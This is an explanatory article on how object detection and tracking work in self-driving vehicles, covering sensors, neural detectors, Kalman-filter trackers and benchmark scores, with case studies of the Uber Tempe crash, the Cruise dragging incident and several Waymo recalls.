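# How AI object detection and tracking fail in navigation: bad light, bad weather, deliberate attack, and how robustness is tested

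## How does a navigation system detect, identify and track objects?

Object detection and tracking software turns a vehicle's raw sensor signals into a list of nearby objects that records what each one is, where it is and how it is moving. Cars with driver assistance, robotaxis, drones and some ships run a version of it. Braking, steering around obstacles and stopping at crossings depend on this list, so the rest of the system cannot respond to an object that is missing from it.

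Detection establishes that an object is present and where it is. Identification, which most papers call classification, assigns the object to a class such as pedestrian, truck or stop sign. Tracking links detections of the same object over time into a record of its identity, position and velocity, called a track. Each of these tasks can fail separately. Software can detect a pedestrian but classify her as a post, or classify two pedestrians correctly in every image but confuse one with the other.

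Engineers have worked on tracking several objects at once since at least the 1970s, according to *HOTA* (Luiten, Ošep and colleagues, 2020). Neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples instead of following hand-written rules, now do most of the detection. An example shows how detection and tracking work together: a woman steps off the kerb about 20 m ahead of a car travelling at 36 km/h.

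### What a camera, a lidar and a radar each measure

A camera records the brightness and colour of the light that reaches each pixel. Edges and colours help to tell a pedestrian from a post, and they make it possible to read a sign or a traffic light. The camera does not measure distance. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) describes a public driving dataset recorded by two cars in Boston and Singapore. Their front camera produces an image 1,600 pixels wide with a 70-degree field of view, so a 1.7 m adult standing 20 m away appears about 97 pixels tall. A 1.3 m child standing 15 m away appears almost the same height. Software that works from one image has to use context to tell the two apart, and the paper lists 3D localisation from images as a hard problem.

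A lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels the 20 m to the pedestrian and the 20 m back in about 133 billionths of a second, and half that time multiplied by the speed of light gives her distance. Reflections from pulses sent in many directions form a point cloud, a set of 3D points on the surfaces around the car. The points become sparse quickly with distance. An object in nuScenes can have as many as 12,000 lidar points at 3 m, but at most 100 at 80 m.

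A radar does something similar with radio waves, and also measures speed from the Doppler shift, the change in frequency that motion causes in an echo. It reaches further than lidar but returns far fewer points, up to 40 per object at 10 m and 10 at 50 m in the nuScenes recordings. The Doppler shift gives only the speed along the line of sight. The woman is walking across the car's path, so nearly all of her own motion is at right angles to the beam, and her echo looks much like a stationary object's.

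| Sensor | Measures directly | Hardware on the nuScenes cars | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Brightness and colour of each pixel | Six, 12 images a second | No direct distance |
| Lidar | Distance and direction of each reflecting point | One with 32 beams, 20 sweeps a second, up to 70 m, accurate to 2 cm | Few points on distant objects, no colour |
| Radar | Distance, and speed along the line of sight | Five, 13 readings a second, up to 250 m, accurate to 0.1 km/h | Very few points, imprecise position |

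Darkness, glare, fog and rain do not affect the three equally, which is one reason to carry several kinds and combine their data, a step that engineers call sensor fusion. The robotaxi company Waymo argues for all three in Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026): lidar for geometry, cameras for signs and lights, radar for speed and for conditions that obscure the cameras. (The company credits its lidar with millimetre precision, much finer than the 2 cm in the table, but gives no measurement to go with the claim.)

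Sensor fusion requires measurements to be synchronised. At 36 km/h a car moves half a metre in 50 milliseconds, so a camera image and a lidar sweep taken 50 milliseconds apart put the same pedestrian in two places. The nuScenes cars deal with this by triggering each camera as the lidar beam passes the centre of that camera's view.

### What a neural detector puts out

A detector takes an image, or a sweep of lidar points, and returns a set of candidate objects. Wu, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Tracking*, write each candidate as

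$$h_i = (b_i,\; c_i,\; \mathbf{p}_i)$$

where $b_i$ gives the position, width and height of a box, $c_i$ is a confidence score between 0 and 1, and $\mathbf{p}_i$ is a list of probabilities, one for each class the network knows. For the woman at the kerb the output might be a box 97 pixels tall, a confidence of 0.62, and class probabilities of 0.90 for pedestrian, 0.07 for cyclist and 0.03 for everything else. The first two numbers belong to detection and the last three to identification. The confidence score is easy to over-read. A value of 0.62 does not mean that 62 in every 100 such boxes hold a real object, unless somebody has checked the network's scores against outcomes and corrected them.

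A network usually returns several overlapping boxes for one person. A clean-up step called non-maximum suppression keeps the most confident box and drops others that overlap it by more than a set amount.

Then comes the confidence threshold. The system discards every box that scores below it, and the choice of value trades missed objects against false ones. Two ratios describe the trade, and *TUMTraf EMOT* (2025), a paper on a dataset of traffic scenes, gives them in their usual form:

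$$\text{Precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} \qquad \text{Recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}$$

TP (true positives) counts correct detections, FP (false positives) counts boxes that match no real object, and FN (false negatives) counts real objects that the detector missed. Suppose a detector gives three pedestrians scores of 0.90, 0.62 and 0.35, and gives a reflection in a shop window 0.55. With the threshold at 0.6, the system keeps only the first two pedestrians, so precision is 1 and recall is 2/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 adds the reflection but not the third pedestrian, so precision drops to 2/3 and recall stays at 2/3. At 0.3, the system keeps all three pedestrians and the reflection, so recall is 1 and precision is 3/4.

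In *Beyond the Survey*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect on real video. They ran seven detectors on MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrians in streets and shopping centres, at thresholds from 0.2 to 0.8. Detection accuracy peaked at about 0.5 to 0.6 for most detectors and at 0.7 for one called YOLOX. They then fed YOLOX's boxes to five trackers on DanceTrack, a set of dance videos. Changing only the threshold could shift a tracker's overall score by more than 5%, and the best results came between 0.5 and 0.7.

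Those values are best only under the benchmark's scoring, which penalizes a missed person and a false detection equally. A carmaker can weight the two errors differently. Hard braking on a motorway for a reflection can cause a rear-end collision, which is a reason to require high confidence there. A car moving slowly past a school has good reason to slow down further even for a weak detection.

### Tracking-by-detection, step by step

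The boxes detected in a single image don't show how fast an object is moving or whether a pedestrian is the same one as in the previous image. Most trackers solve this by taking the detector's boxes and then linking them across images, a design called tracking-by-detection. The template is SORT, from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (2016). It is small and very fast, running at 260 updates a second according to *An Analysis of Kalman Filter based Object Tracking Methods* (2025). In *Tracking-by-detection in Multi-object Tracking*, Yang, Shim and colleagues (2026) still use it as the starting point for comparing ten years of refinements.

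Each new frame begins with a prediction. For every track, a Kalman filter (a method from 1960 for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements) works out where the object should be now. SORT assumes that the object keeps its last velocity. The filter carries an uncertainty, the variance, along with each estimate, and prediction always makes the variance larger. In one dimension, with position $x$, velocity $v$, time step $\Delta t$, variance $P$ and an allowance $Q$ for unpredictable movement, a simplified form is

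$$x_{\text{pred}} = x + v\,\Delta t \qquad P_{\text{pred}} = P + Q$$

The next step, association, decides which new detection belongs to which existing track. SORT compares every predicted box with every detected box by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU is 1 for a perfect fit and 0 for no overlap. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for optimal pairing, then finds the one-to-one pairs with the highest total IoU. Choosing the best single pair first can lower this total. Suppose track A has an IoU of 0.60 with detection 1 and 0.50 with detection 2, while track B has 0.55 with detection 1 and 0.05 with detection 2. If A takes detection 1, B is left with an IoU of 0.05, and SORT rejects pairs below a set minimum. The Hungarian algorithm gives A detection 2 and B detection 1, for a total of 1.05 instead of 0.65.

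Overlap works poorly for small objects. A pedestrian seen from above is perhaps half a metre across, so a position error of 60 cm leaves two boxes that do not touch. For this reason, Caesar and colleagues score detectors by the distance between centres, and trackers can match by distance too. A common choice is the Mahalanobis distance, which divides the gap between prediction and detection by the gap expected from the uncertainties. Some trackers also compare appearance. Deep SORT, a 2017 successor to SORT, uses a second network to turn the picture inside each box into a list of numbers, then checks how similar two lists are.

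Once a detection has a track, the filter blends the prediction with the measurement. The weight on the measurement is the Kalman gain $K$, which depends only on the two variances. With $z$ for the measured position and $R$ for its variance:

$$K = \frac{P_{\text{pred}}}{P_{\text{pred}} + R} \qquad x_{\text{new}} = x_{\text{pred}} + K\,(z - x_{\text{pred}}) \qquad P_{\text{new}} = (1-K)\,P_{\text{pred}}$$

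For example, the filter might predict that the woman is 20.0 m from the car, with a variance of 1.0 m², while the new detection puts her at 21.0 m, with a variance of 0.25 m². The gain is 1.0 / (1.0 + 0.25) = 0.8. The new estimate is 20.0 + 0.8 × (21.0 − 20.0) = 20.8 m, and its variance is (1 − 0.8) × 1.0 = 0.2 m², lower than that of either the prediction or the detection. The estimate moves most of the way to the detection because the detection was more precise than the prediction. If the sensor had been much noisier, with a variance of 4 m², the gain would have been 0.2 and the estimate 20.2 m.

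All of this depends on $R$ being about right. In the basic version, an engineer fixes $R$ in advance, so a blurred box shifts the track as much as a sharp one. One refinement adjusts the update by the detector's confidence score. When Yang and colleagues added it to their baseline, overall tracking scores rose on all three of their video sets, but only by 0.1 to 1.1 points out of 100.

A detection that matches no existing track starts a new one, which is tentative at first because the detection may be false. In Deep SORT, which *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking with a Deep Association Metric* (2017) introduced, a new track stays tentative for its first three frames. At 12 frames a second, that is a quarter of a second, during which the car in the example travels 2.5 m. When an existing track matches no detection, the tracker relies on prediction alone. The track's variance grows with each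 frame, and the tracker deletes the track after a set number of misses. If the object then reappears, SORT gives it a new identity and does not recover its earlier history.

The threshold problem also affects tracking, but less severely. ByteTrack, another descendant of SORT, matches high-confidence boxes to tracks first, then tries to match low-confidence boxes to the tracks that remain. A weak detection is better evidence of a pedestrian where the tracker already expects one than on an empty road, so ByteTrack can use it to continue a track.

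Still, better linking cannot make up for a poor detector. Ma and colleagues combined eight trackers with eight detectors and found that better detectors raised tracking scores by more than 10%, while better linking raised them by less than 5%. Given the same boxes, SORT, a ten-year-old tracker, came close to most of its successors. YOLOv11, one of the newest detectors tested, did badly with every tracker because it had been trained only on general photographs and not retrained on this kind of video. YOLOX, an older design, had been retrained on such video and found far more of the people.

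### From track to brakes

The track now puts the woman 20.8 m away, and a second filter of the same kind, for her sideways position, estimates that she is walking towards the lane at 1.4 m/s. A prediction module extends this into a path. If she is 2.5 m from the car's line of travel, she will reach it in about 1.8 seconds, and the car, at 10 m/s, will cover the 20.8 m in about 2.1 seconds. Planning software compares the paths, finds that they meet, and applies the brakes. With half a second of delay and firm braking at 6 m/s², the car stops in roughly 13 m, leaving 7 to 8 m to spare. Any further delay reduces this margin, and losing 0.7 seconds to missed detections and track probation uses up nearly all of it.

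Who must catch such a failure depends on the kind of system. With driver assistance, a human must watch the road constantly and take over when the software makes a mistake. Driver assistance includes automatic emergency braking, which acts only when it detects an imminent collision, and systems that steer and keep speed for long stretches, which the industry calls Level 2. In driverless operation (Level 4), nobody in the vehicle supervises. The system must handle everything within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, light and speeds its makers designed it for, and bring the car to a safe state when it cannot go on. Waymo calls the idea of reaching Level 4 by improving a Level 2 system "a false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in this claim, since it sells a driverless service and competes with firms taking that approach. Regardless of that interest, as long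 as a human may step in during testing, nobody can see how the software would have performed alone.

### Modular, joint and end-to-end designs

The chain from detector to tracker to predictor to planner is a modular design. Engineers can inspect each part's output and swap one detector for another without changing the rest. But each part passes on only a summary. A tracker that receives a box with a score of 0.4 has no access to the pixels to determine why the score was low.

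Joint detection-and-tracking models do both jobs in one network. *FEMOT* (2026), a paper on tracking with two kinds of camera, sorts current trackers into tracking-by-detection, joint models that output boxes together with cues for linking them, and a more recent query-based family. *Out of Sight, Out of Track* (Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains how query-based trackers work. A track query is a list of numbers that encodes one object's motion and appearance so far. For each frame, the network takes the track queries from the previous frame, adds blank detection queries for new objects, and processes both sets together with the image. It outputs a box and a class score for every query, and an updating module turns the queries that hold real objects into track queries for the next frame. Once deployed, the tracker uses no Kalman filter or Hungarian matching, because the network has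 learned to link objects between frames. The number of track queries has a fixed limit, whereas SORT can open any number of tracks.

It is unsettled whether joint detection and tracking works better than tracking-by-detection. Although *FutrTrack* (2025) proposes a query-based tracker, it states that joint and query-based methods often fail to beat simple tracking-by-detection in practice. Ma and colleagues found that query-based trackers are less sensitive to changes in detection quality but need much more computation, and they describe tracking-by-detection as still the dominant approach. In contrast, *Exploring Simple 3D Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports that a joint lidar model scored 60.0 on the nuScenes driving dataset, against 51.2 for a Kalman-filter tracker, on a 100-point scale that averages tracking accuracy over several levels of recall. The gap was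 57.6 to 36.0 for motorcycles, but there was none for trucks. The two systems used different detection networks, so the overall gain cannot all be attributed to joint tracking.

A pure end-to-end driving network goes further, turning sensor data into steering and braking commands without having to produce a list of objects in between. (The tracking literature also calls its joint models "end-to-end", but those still output boxes and tracks.) Training can tune every layer of the driving network towards good driving, and no hand-made summary throws information away. But when such a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, investigators have no track to examine.

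Waymo's present system falls between the two. Waymo says that the industry started with separate models for jobs such as finding pedestrians, tracking cars and reading traffic lights, and that it now relies on fewer, larger ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a sensor fusion encoder that combines camera, lidar and radar data over time. The encoder outputs explicit objects and embeddings, which are lists of learned numbers that carry whatever the object list leaves out. A vision-language model, a network trained on both images and text, handles unusual scenes that need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is still clear. A decoder takes both streams, predicts what other road users will do and proposes a path for the car, which a separate layer then checks against physical limits and traffic law. Training signals flow through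 the whole model, as in an end-to-end network, but the objects remain available for checking. *ML at Waymo*, a slide deck by Waymo's head of machine-learning platform (Tsui, 2026), shows the same layout. Neither source describes how the encoder keeps one pedestrian's identity from frame to frame, so an outsider cannot tell whether it still uses anything like a Kalman filter.

There is less public evidence about other companies. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, the vision-language part of Waymo's model is close to how Tesla and the British firm Wayve describe their own systems, and Waymo adds a sensor fusion encoder. That comparison relies on the companies' own accounts. So in 2026 at least one large driverless fleet runs a hybrid that still produces explicit objects, while two well-known rivals describe systems that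 are closer to end-to-end. Modular trackers remain the standard subject of published research, including most of the research on how tracking fails.

### How researchers score detectors and trackers

The standard score for detection is mean average precision, or mAP. Sweep the confidence threshold from high to low, plot precision against recall at each setting, and the area under the curve is the average precision (AP) for one class. The mean over all classes is mAP. What counts as a correct detection varies. Many benchmarks require a minimum IoU; nuScenes requires the centre of the detected object to lie within a distance $d$ of the true one, and averages over four distances (0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m) as well as over the set of classes $C$:

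$$\text{mAP} = \frac{1}{|C|\,|D|}\sum_{c \in C}\sum_{d \in D} \text{AP}_{c,d}$$

Here $D$ is the set of four distances. Because mAP averages over every confidence threshold, it does not measure how well the detector performs at the threshold the car's engineers picked. Ma and colleagues dropped mAP from their tracking experiments for this reason.

Tracking has three common scores. Multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA) adds up the errors and divides by the number of true objects, counted once per frame:

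$$\text{MOTA} = 1 - \frac{FN + FP + IDSW}{GT}$$

IDSW is the number of identity switches and GT is the number of true object positions. Two pedestrians in view for 50 frames make 100 true positions. If the tracker misses 10 of them, reports 5 false positives and switches an object's identity once, MOTA is 1 − 16/100 = 0.84. MOTA can fall below zero if there are enough false positives.

An identity switch is an error in which a track passes from one real object to another. MOTA uses a narrower definition, which Luiten and colleagues give as a real object having a different track number from the one it had when the tracker last found it. If a track moves from a pedestrian who has just walked out of view to one who has just appeared, MOTA counts no switch because the second pedestrian had no earlier number, even though the track applies the first pedestrian's velocity to the second.

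IDF1 looks at whole trajectories. It pairs each real trajectory with at most one track, in the way that gives the best overall fit, and then counts the positions on which the pairs agree (IDTP), the track positions left over (IDFP) and the true positions left over (IDFN):

$$\text{IDF1} = \frac{2\,IDTP}{2\,IDTP + IDFP + IDFN}$$

Higher order tracking accuracy (HOTA), which Luiten and colleagues proposed because MOTA leans towards detection and IDF1 towards association, is the geometric mean of a score for each:

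$$\text{HOTA}_\alpha = \sqrt{\text{DetA}_\alpha \cdot \text{AssA}_\alpha} \qquad \text{DetA}_\alpha = \frac{TP}{TP + FN + FP}$$

Each correct detection matches a real object to a track. Its score is the number of positions that belong to both the object and the track, divided by the number that belong to at least one of them. AssA is the average of these scores. The subscript $\alpha$ is the overlap that a box needs to count as correct, and the final HOTA is the mean over 19 values of $\alpha$ from 0.05 to 0.95.

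MOTA, IDF1 and HOTA can differ widely for the same tracking output. If a pedestrian is in view for 100 frames, a tracker might draw a perfect box around her in every frame but give her a new identity at frame 51. MOTA counts one error in 100, so it is 0.99. IDF1 can match her with only one of the two tracks, which leaves half her positions unmatched, so it is 0.50. DetA is 1 and AssA is 0.5, which makes HOTA 0.71. The scores also differ on real footage. On DanceTrack, where the dancers look alike and constantly cross paths, a basic tracker tested by Yang and colleagues scored 91.5 out of 100 on MOTA but 56.4 on IDF1 and 55.7 on HOTA.

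The score that matters depends on what the vehicle does with the output. Luiten and colleagues suggest that a driver-assistance system mainly needs to find every pedestrian without reporting any who aren't there, and can tolerate some confusion about which pedestrian is which. Predicting where someone will walk next, they suggest, requires tracks that do not mix people up. None of the four formulas includes distance from the car, so a pedestrian missed at 5 m counts the same as one missed at 50 m.

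## Which perception failures have caused crashes and recalls?

Benchmark scores average over thousands of objects, whereas crash investigators trace one object through every step of the software. They can therefore tell whether the error was in detecting the object, identifying it, tracking it, predicting where it would go, or deciding what the car should do. In the best-documented American cases, the software had usually detected the person or hazard, and the error came later.

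### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into an experimental self-driving car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) on a dry road with street lighting. An Uber employee in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

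The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's recorded data from Uber. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) therefore lists what the software made of the woman at each moment:

| Seconds before impact | Class assigned | Predicted path | Car's response |
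|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | None |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | None |
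| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Recognises an emergency, withholds braking for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alarm, plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The radar detected the woman when the car was still about 110 m away, and the lidar detected her 0.4 seconds later. But the software never classified her as a pedestrian, and it didn't predict that she would walk across the road until she was already in front of the car.

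Uber's software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had already detected it, which reveals sideways movement. The software assigned the goal based on the object's class. Anything in a traffic lane that it classified as a vehicle or a bicycle normally got the goal of following that lane. An object classified as "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's way.

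Whenever the class changed, the path predictor stopped using that history. With only one position to go on, it treated the woman as a new, stationary object, even though the sensors had recorded her movement. Someone walking at an ordinary 1.4 m/s covers almost 8 m in 5.6 seconds.

The wrong class erased the evidence of her crossing and also led the software to expect the wrong path. At 3.9 and again at 2.5 seconds before impact, the class had lasted long enough for a little history to build up. The software still predicted that she would travel along the left lane, because that was the goal it assigned to vehicles and bicycles.

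NTSB attributes the failure to classify her to a design that made no allowance for jaywalking pedestrians. But it notes elsewhere that the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk for anyone it continually classified as a pedestrian, so a correct and stable classification might have been enough to predict hers. The agency also states that the system tracked her until the crash. The fault was therefore in classification and in how prediction depended on it, since the predictor did not use the positions the tracker had.

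Uber's rules for emergency braking worsened the effects of the late prediction. The software limited braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. When avoiding a collision required more than that, the software withheld braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. If the car still could not avoid the collision after that second, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gently rather than brake hard to reduce the impact.

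Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 50 m from the woman 2.6 seconds before impact and needed about 42 m to stop within Uber's braking limits. A correct prediction then would have allowed an ordinary stop. At 1.2 seconds, the car was about 22 m away and needed about 27 m to stop, even if it immediately braked at the full 7 m/s². The one-second delay used up 19 of those 22 m. Braking within the limits for the whole distance would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph, from the actual 39 mph.

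Uber told investigators that it withheld braking because false alarms could have caused violent manoeuvres for hazards that did not exist. This is the same trade-off between missed and false objects, and Uber relied on the human operator to catch what the system missed. But the car did not alert her when the one-second delay began. She was looking down at the centre console for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone had been streaming a television show throughout the trip.

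The NTSB gave the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, with Uber's inadequate safety culture as a contributing factor. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The pedestrian becomes visible in the car's forward camera recording only about 2 seconds before impact, but four nights later a police officer driving the same car at 5 mph could see a stand-in in dark clothing from 637 feet (194 m). Darkness is a poor explanation for the software's errors too, because lidar and radar supply their own illumination and every classification in the NTSB's timeline came from one of them.

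The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever the self-driving system was active. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement. In 17 of them, its system avoided a collision by slowing the car enough for her to walk clear. In the other three, it cut the impact speed to below 10 mph. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's pedestrian function was designed for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed for most of its approach.

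After the crash, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its classification changed, removed the one-second delay, allowed braking to build up four times as fast and left Volvo's system switched on. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber then ran the crash data through the new software, which classified the woman as a pedestrian 88 m away and began braking more than 4 seconds before the original time of impact. This result deserves some caution because Uber ran the test itself, on the one crash its engineers had studied most closely. The new version also contained other changes, so the test doesn't show how much the saved history contributed. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms, but only from tests at up to 25 mph.

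### A pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi

The worst failure in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 came after the collision, whereas in Tempe the software failed before it. A human-driven car hit a woman in the lane next to a driverless robotaxi and threw her into the robotaxi's path. The robotaxi belonged to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving unit, which later hired the engineering consultancy Exponent to find the technical cause.

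Exponent found that the robotaxi had accurately detected, classified and tracked the woman before the other car hit her, according to IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership*. It also concluded that the robotaxi could not have predicted the accident. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software registered the other car's collision and slowed the robotaxi slightly a fraction of a second before it hit her too. Smart Cities Dive reports that the robotaxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h).

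She then fell out of view of the lidar detection system. The robotaxi stopped, then moved towards the side of the road with her underneath at up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h), dragging her about 20 feet (6 m). She survived with serious injuries.

According to CarSifu's *How GM's Cruise robotaxi tech failures led it to drag pedestrian*, Exponent traced the decision to move to several errors: the software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her and had the car's own position wrong. The first is a detection and tracking error. The second belongs to a separate task, which relies on data from the collision rather than a box in an image. The third is an error in localisation, the task of finding the car's own position, which detection and tracking scores don't measure.

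The decision to move was wrong even given the bad data. Clearing the lane makes sense after a minor collision, but the software had tracked a person directly ahead until moments before impact, and she could not have walked away in the time available. Deleting a track after a few missed detections is reasonable when a car has turned a corner, but dangerous when a person disappears at the front bumper. A rule against moving until the software had accounted for her would have kept the car still, regardless of what the lidar detected.

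On 24 October 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise acknowledged that one stated reason was its failure to disclose the dragging when it met officials the morning after the crash. Cruise itself commissioned the investigations, from Exponent and the law firm Quinn Emanuel. According to Koopman (2024), a safety researcher who reconstructed the crash from both parts of the published document, it has 109 pages on who knew and said what, and a partly redacted 86-page technical analysis. Press summaries also need care, because Luu, who published detailed notes on the law firm's report, suspected that four of the five news stories he read were by people who had not read it.

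### A towed pickup and a utility pole

Waymo's recalls involve much less harm and are less well documented. Most public information comes from defect reports that manufacturers write and file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, a recall rarely requires taking a car to a garage. Waymo (2024) explained that it used the towed-pickup recall notice to tell the public about a software update it had begun installing two months earlier.

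That recall followed two collisions in Phoenix, Arizona, on 11 December 2023. A tow truck was pulling a pickup backwards along a shared centre turn lane, and the pickup stuck out at an angle into the next lane. A Waymo car coming from behind in that lane hit the pickup. The tow truck carried on, and several minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and nobody was hurt. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo blamed an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion.

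Vehicles normally travel roughly where their wheels point, so prediction software can estimate a vehicle's path from its position and heading. This pickup faced backwards with its rearmost wheels turned, and it went wherever the tow truck pulled it. Waymo did not disclose which path its software predicted, but a path that took the pickup out of the lane would explain why the car kept going.

After the first collision, the next Waymo car to meet the pickup was likely to repeat the error, because all the Waymo cars in the area ran the same software. A second human driver might well have judged the strange load correctly. Waymo recalled all 444 vehicles that could run driverless on the old version of the software and finished updating them by 12 January 2024.

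The utility pole crash seems to have depended on how the car's software rated and mapped the pole, rather than on a simple failure to detect it. On 21 May 2024, an empty Waymo car in a Phoenix alley hit a wooden pole while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), such a collision required several conditions at once. The pole stood within the road boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The perception system had given the pole a low "damage score". The pole was also in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

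The software must have detected the poles, because it gave them a damage score. Geo News' *Google's self-driving robotaxis recalled again after software issue* (2026) nevertheless describes this recall as concerning the car's "detection response" to poles. Waymo does not define the damage score, but it seems to be an estimate of how much harm a collision with the object would do. A car needs such an estimate to avoid braking for every plastic bag. The estimate for a solid pole was far too low, so the software misidentified the pole in the broad sense of misjudging what sort of object it was.

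The map should have had a hard edge around the pole, which would have kept the car away even with a bad score. Waymo corrected both the software and the map in all 672 affected vehicles by 6 June 2024.

### Flooded roads and school buses

The flood recall of May 2026 is the clearest case of a car that detected a hazard and drove into it. On 20 April, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Geo News reported that this happened in San Antonio, Texas, during extreme weather. Waymo wrote in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected "potentially untraversable flood water" and continued at reduced speed. Waymo describes the defect as one in which, on faster roads, the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting such water.

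The perception step produced the right warning, and the vehicle's slowing is evidence that the warning reached the part of the software that controls speed. That part then responded wrongly, so this was not a perception failure.

There is still room for doubt in the word "potentially". A camera or lidar can register the surface of the water without revealing how deep it is, so the software may have been unsure whether the car could get through. Uncertainty of this kind calls for a decision rule. Let $p$ be the probability that the road is impassable, $L$ the loss from driving into deep water and $S$ the loss from stopping for nothing. Stopping is better on average when

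$$p\,L > (1-p)\,S \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{S}{S+L}$$

If driving into deep water is 20 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability $p$ that the water is deep exceeds about 5%. On a fast road, where stopping risks a rear-end collision, driving into deep water may be only 4 times as bad, and the threshold rises to 20%. These numbers are only illustrations. Slowing down helps only if the car uses the extra time to look again and then stops.

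Waymo has not published the probability its software computed or the threshold it applied. Either a better depth estimate or a more cautious threshold could have prevented the event, but Waymo describes the defect as lying in the response. The first remedy, which covered 3,791 vehicles, supports that description only weakly. It used weather restrictions and map changes to keep the cars away from fast roads at risk of flooding, which would help whether the depth estimate or the response was at fault. In its letter acknowledging the recall, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy.

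A December 2025 recall has the same structure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights drove on before the bus had turned off the lights or retracted its stop arm. The cars had presumably detected and identified the bus. Determining when they may leave is harder, because the car must wait, and the software must keep monitoring the lights and stop arm, until they change.

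Waymo's software update does not seem to have fixed the problem. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had failed, according to *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, a Straits Times article based on a Reuters report. Most of the violations came after Waymo said it had deployed the fix.

### Closed lanes and a hidden police officer

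In a construction zone, a detector can put a correct box around every cone and sign and still miss that together they close a lane. The usual benchmarks do not test this kind of identification.

Waymo documented 13 such events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In Phoenix, on 11 and 19 April 2026, six cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned freeway construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, on 18 May, seven cars drove between cones into lanes with active construction. A passenger in one May incident told CBS News that the car had sped through the zone with police in pursuit (*Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*).

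Waymo said that in the California events its software was "inappropriately prioritizing" other freeway hazards "and/or" failing to recognise the zone. The first is a decision error and the second an identification error, so the explanation leaves open whether perception failed. A car that swerves through cones to avoid a truck, for example, may have identified the cones correctly. Waymo addressed both possibilities by improving its recognition of zones, giving them higher priority, and making its cars slow down when they might be inside one. The update reached all driverless vehicles by 29 June.

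It was not enough to prevent eight more closed-lane incidents involving Waymo cars between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. None caused a collision or an injury. In a related case, a Waymo car briefly used the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were holding traffic back with a rolling roadblock. A detector registers a police car in a roadblock as a vehicle with a position and a speed, but the order not to pass has to be inferred from how the police are driving.

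California banned Waymo from its freeways in November, and the company suspended freeway trips nationwide. Waymo then recalled its whole driverless fleet, 4,488 vehicles, over how the cars handle closed lanes. By the end of the month, its only remedy was to keep them off freeways. It is unclear whether eleven incidents in about six weeks is an improvement on the spring, because a comparison would require knowing how many closed lanes the cars handled properly.

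Waymo filed a separate recall on the same day over police hand signals, after a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then had its view of the officer temporarily blocked. *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, on the car-enthusiast site AutoSpies, dates the crash to 8 May 2026. It says the car stopped when the officer signalled, lost sight of him behind crossing traffic, then pulled forward into a vehicle coming from behind a large obstruction. The Reuters report confirms the outline but not those details.

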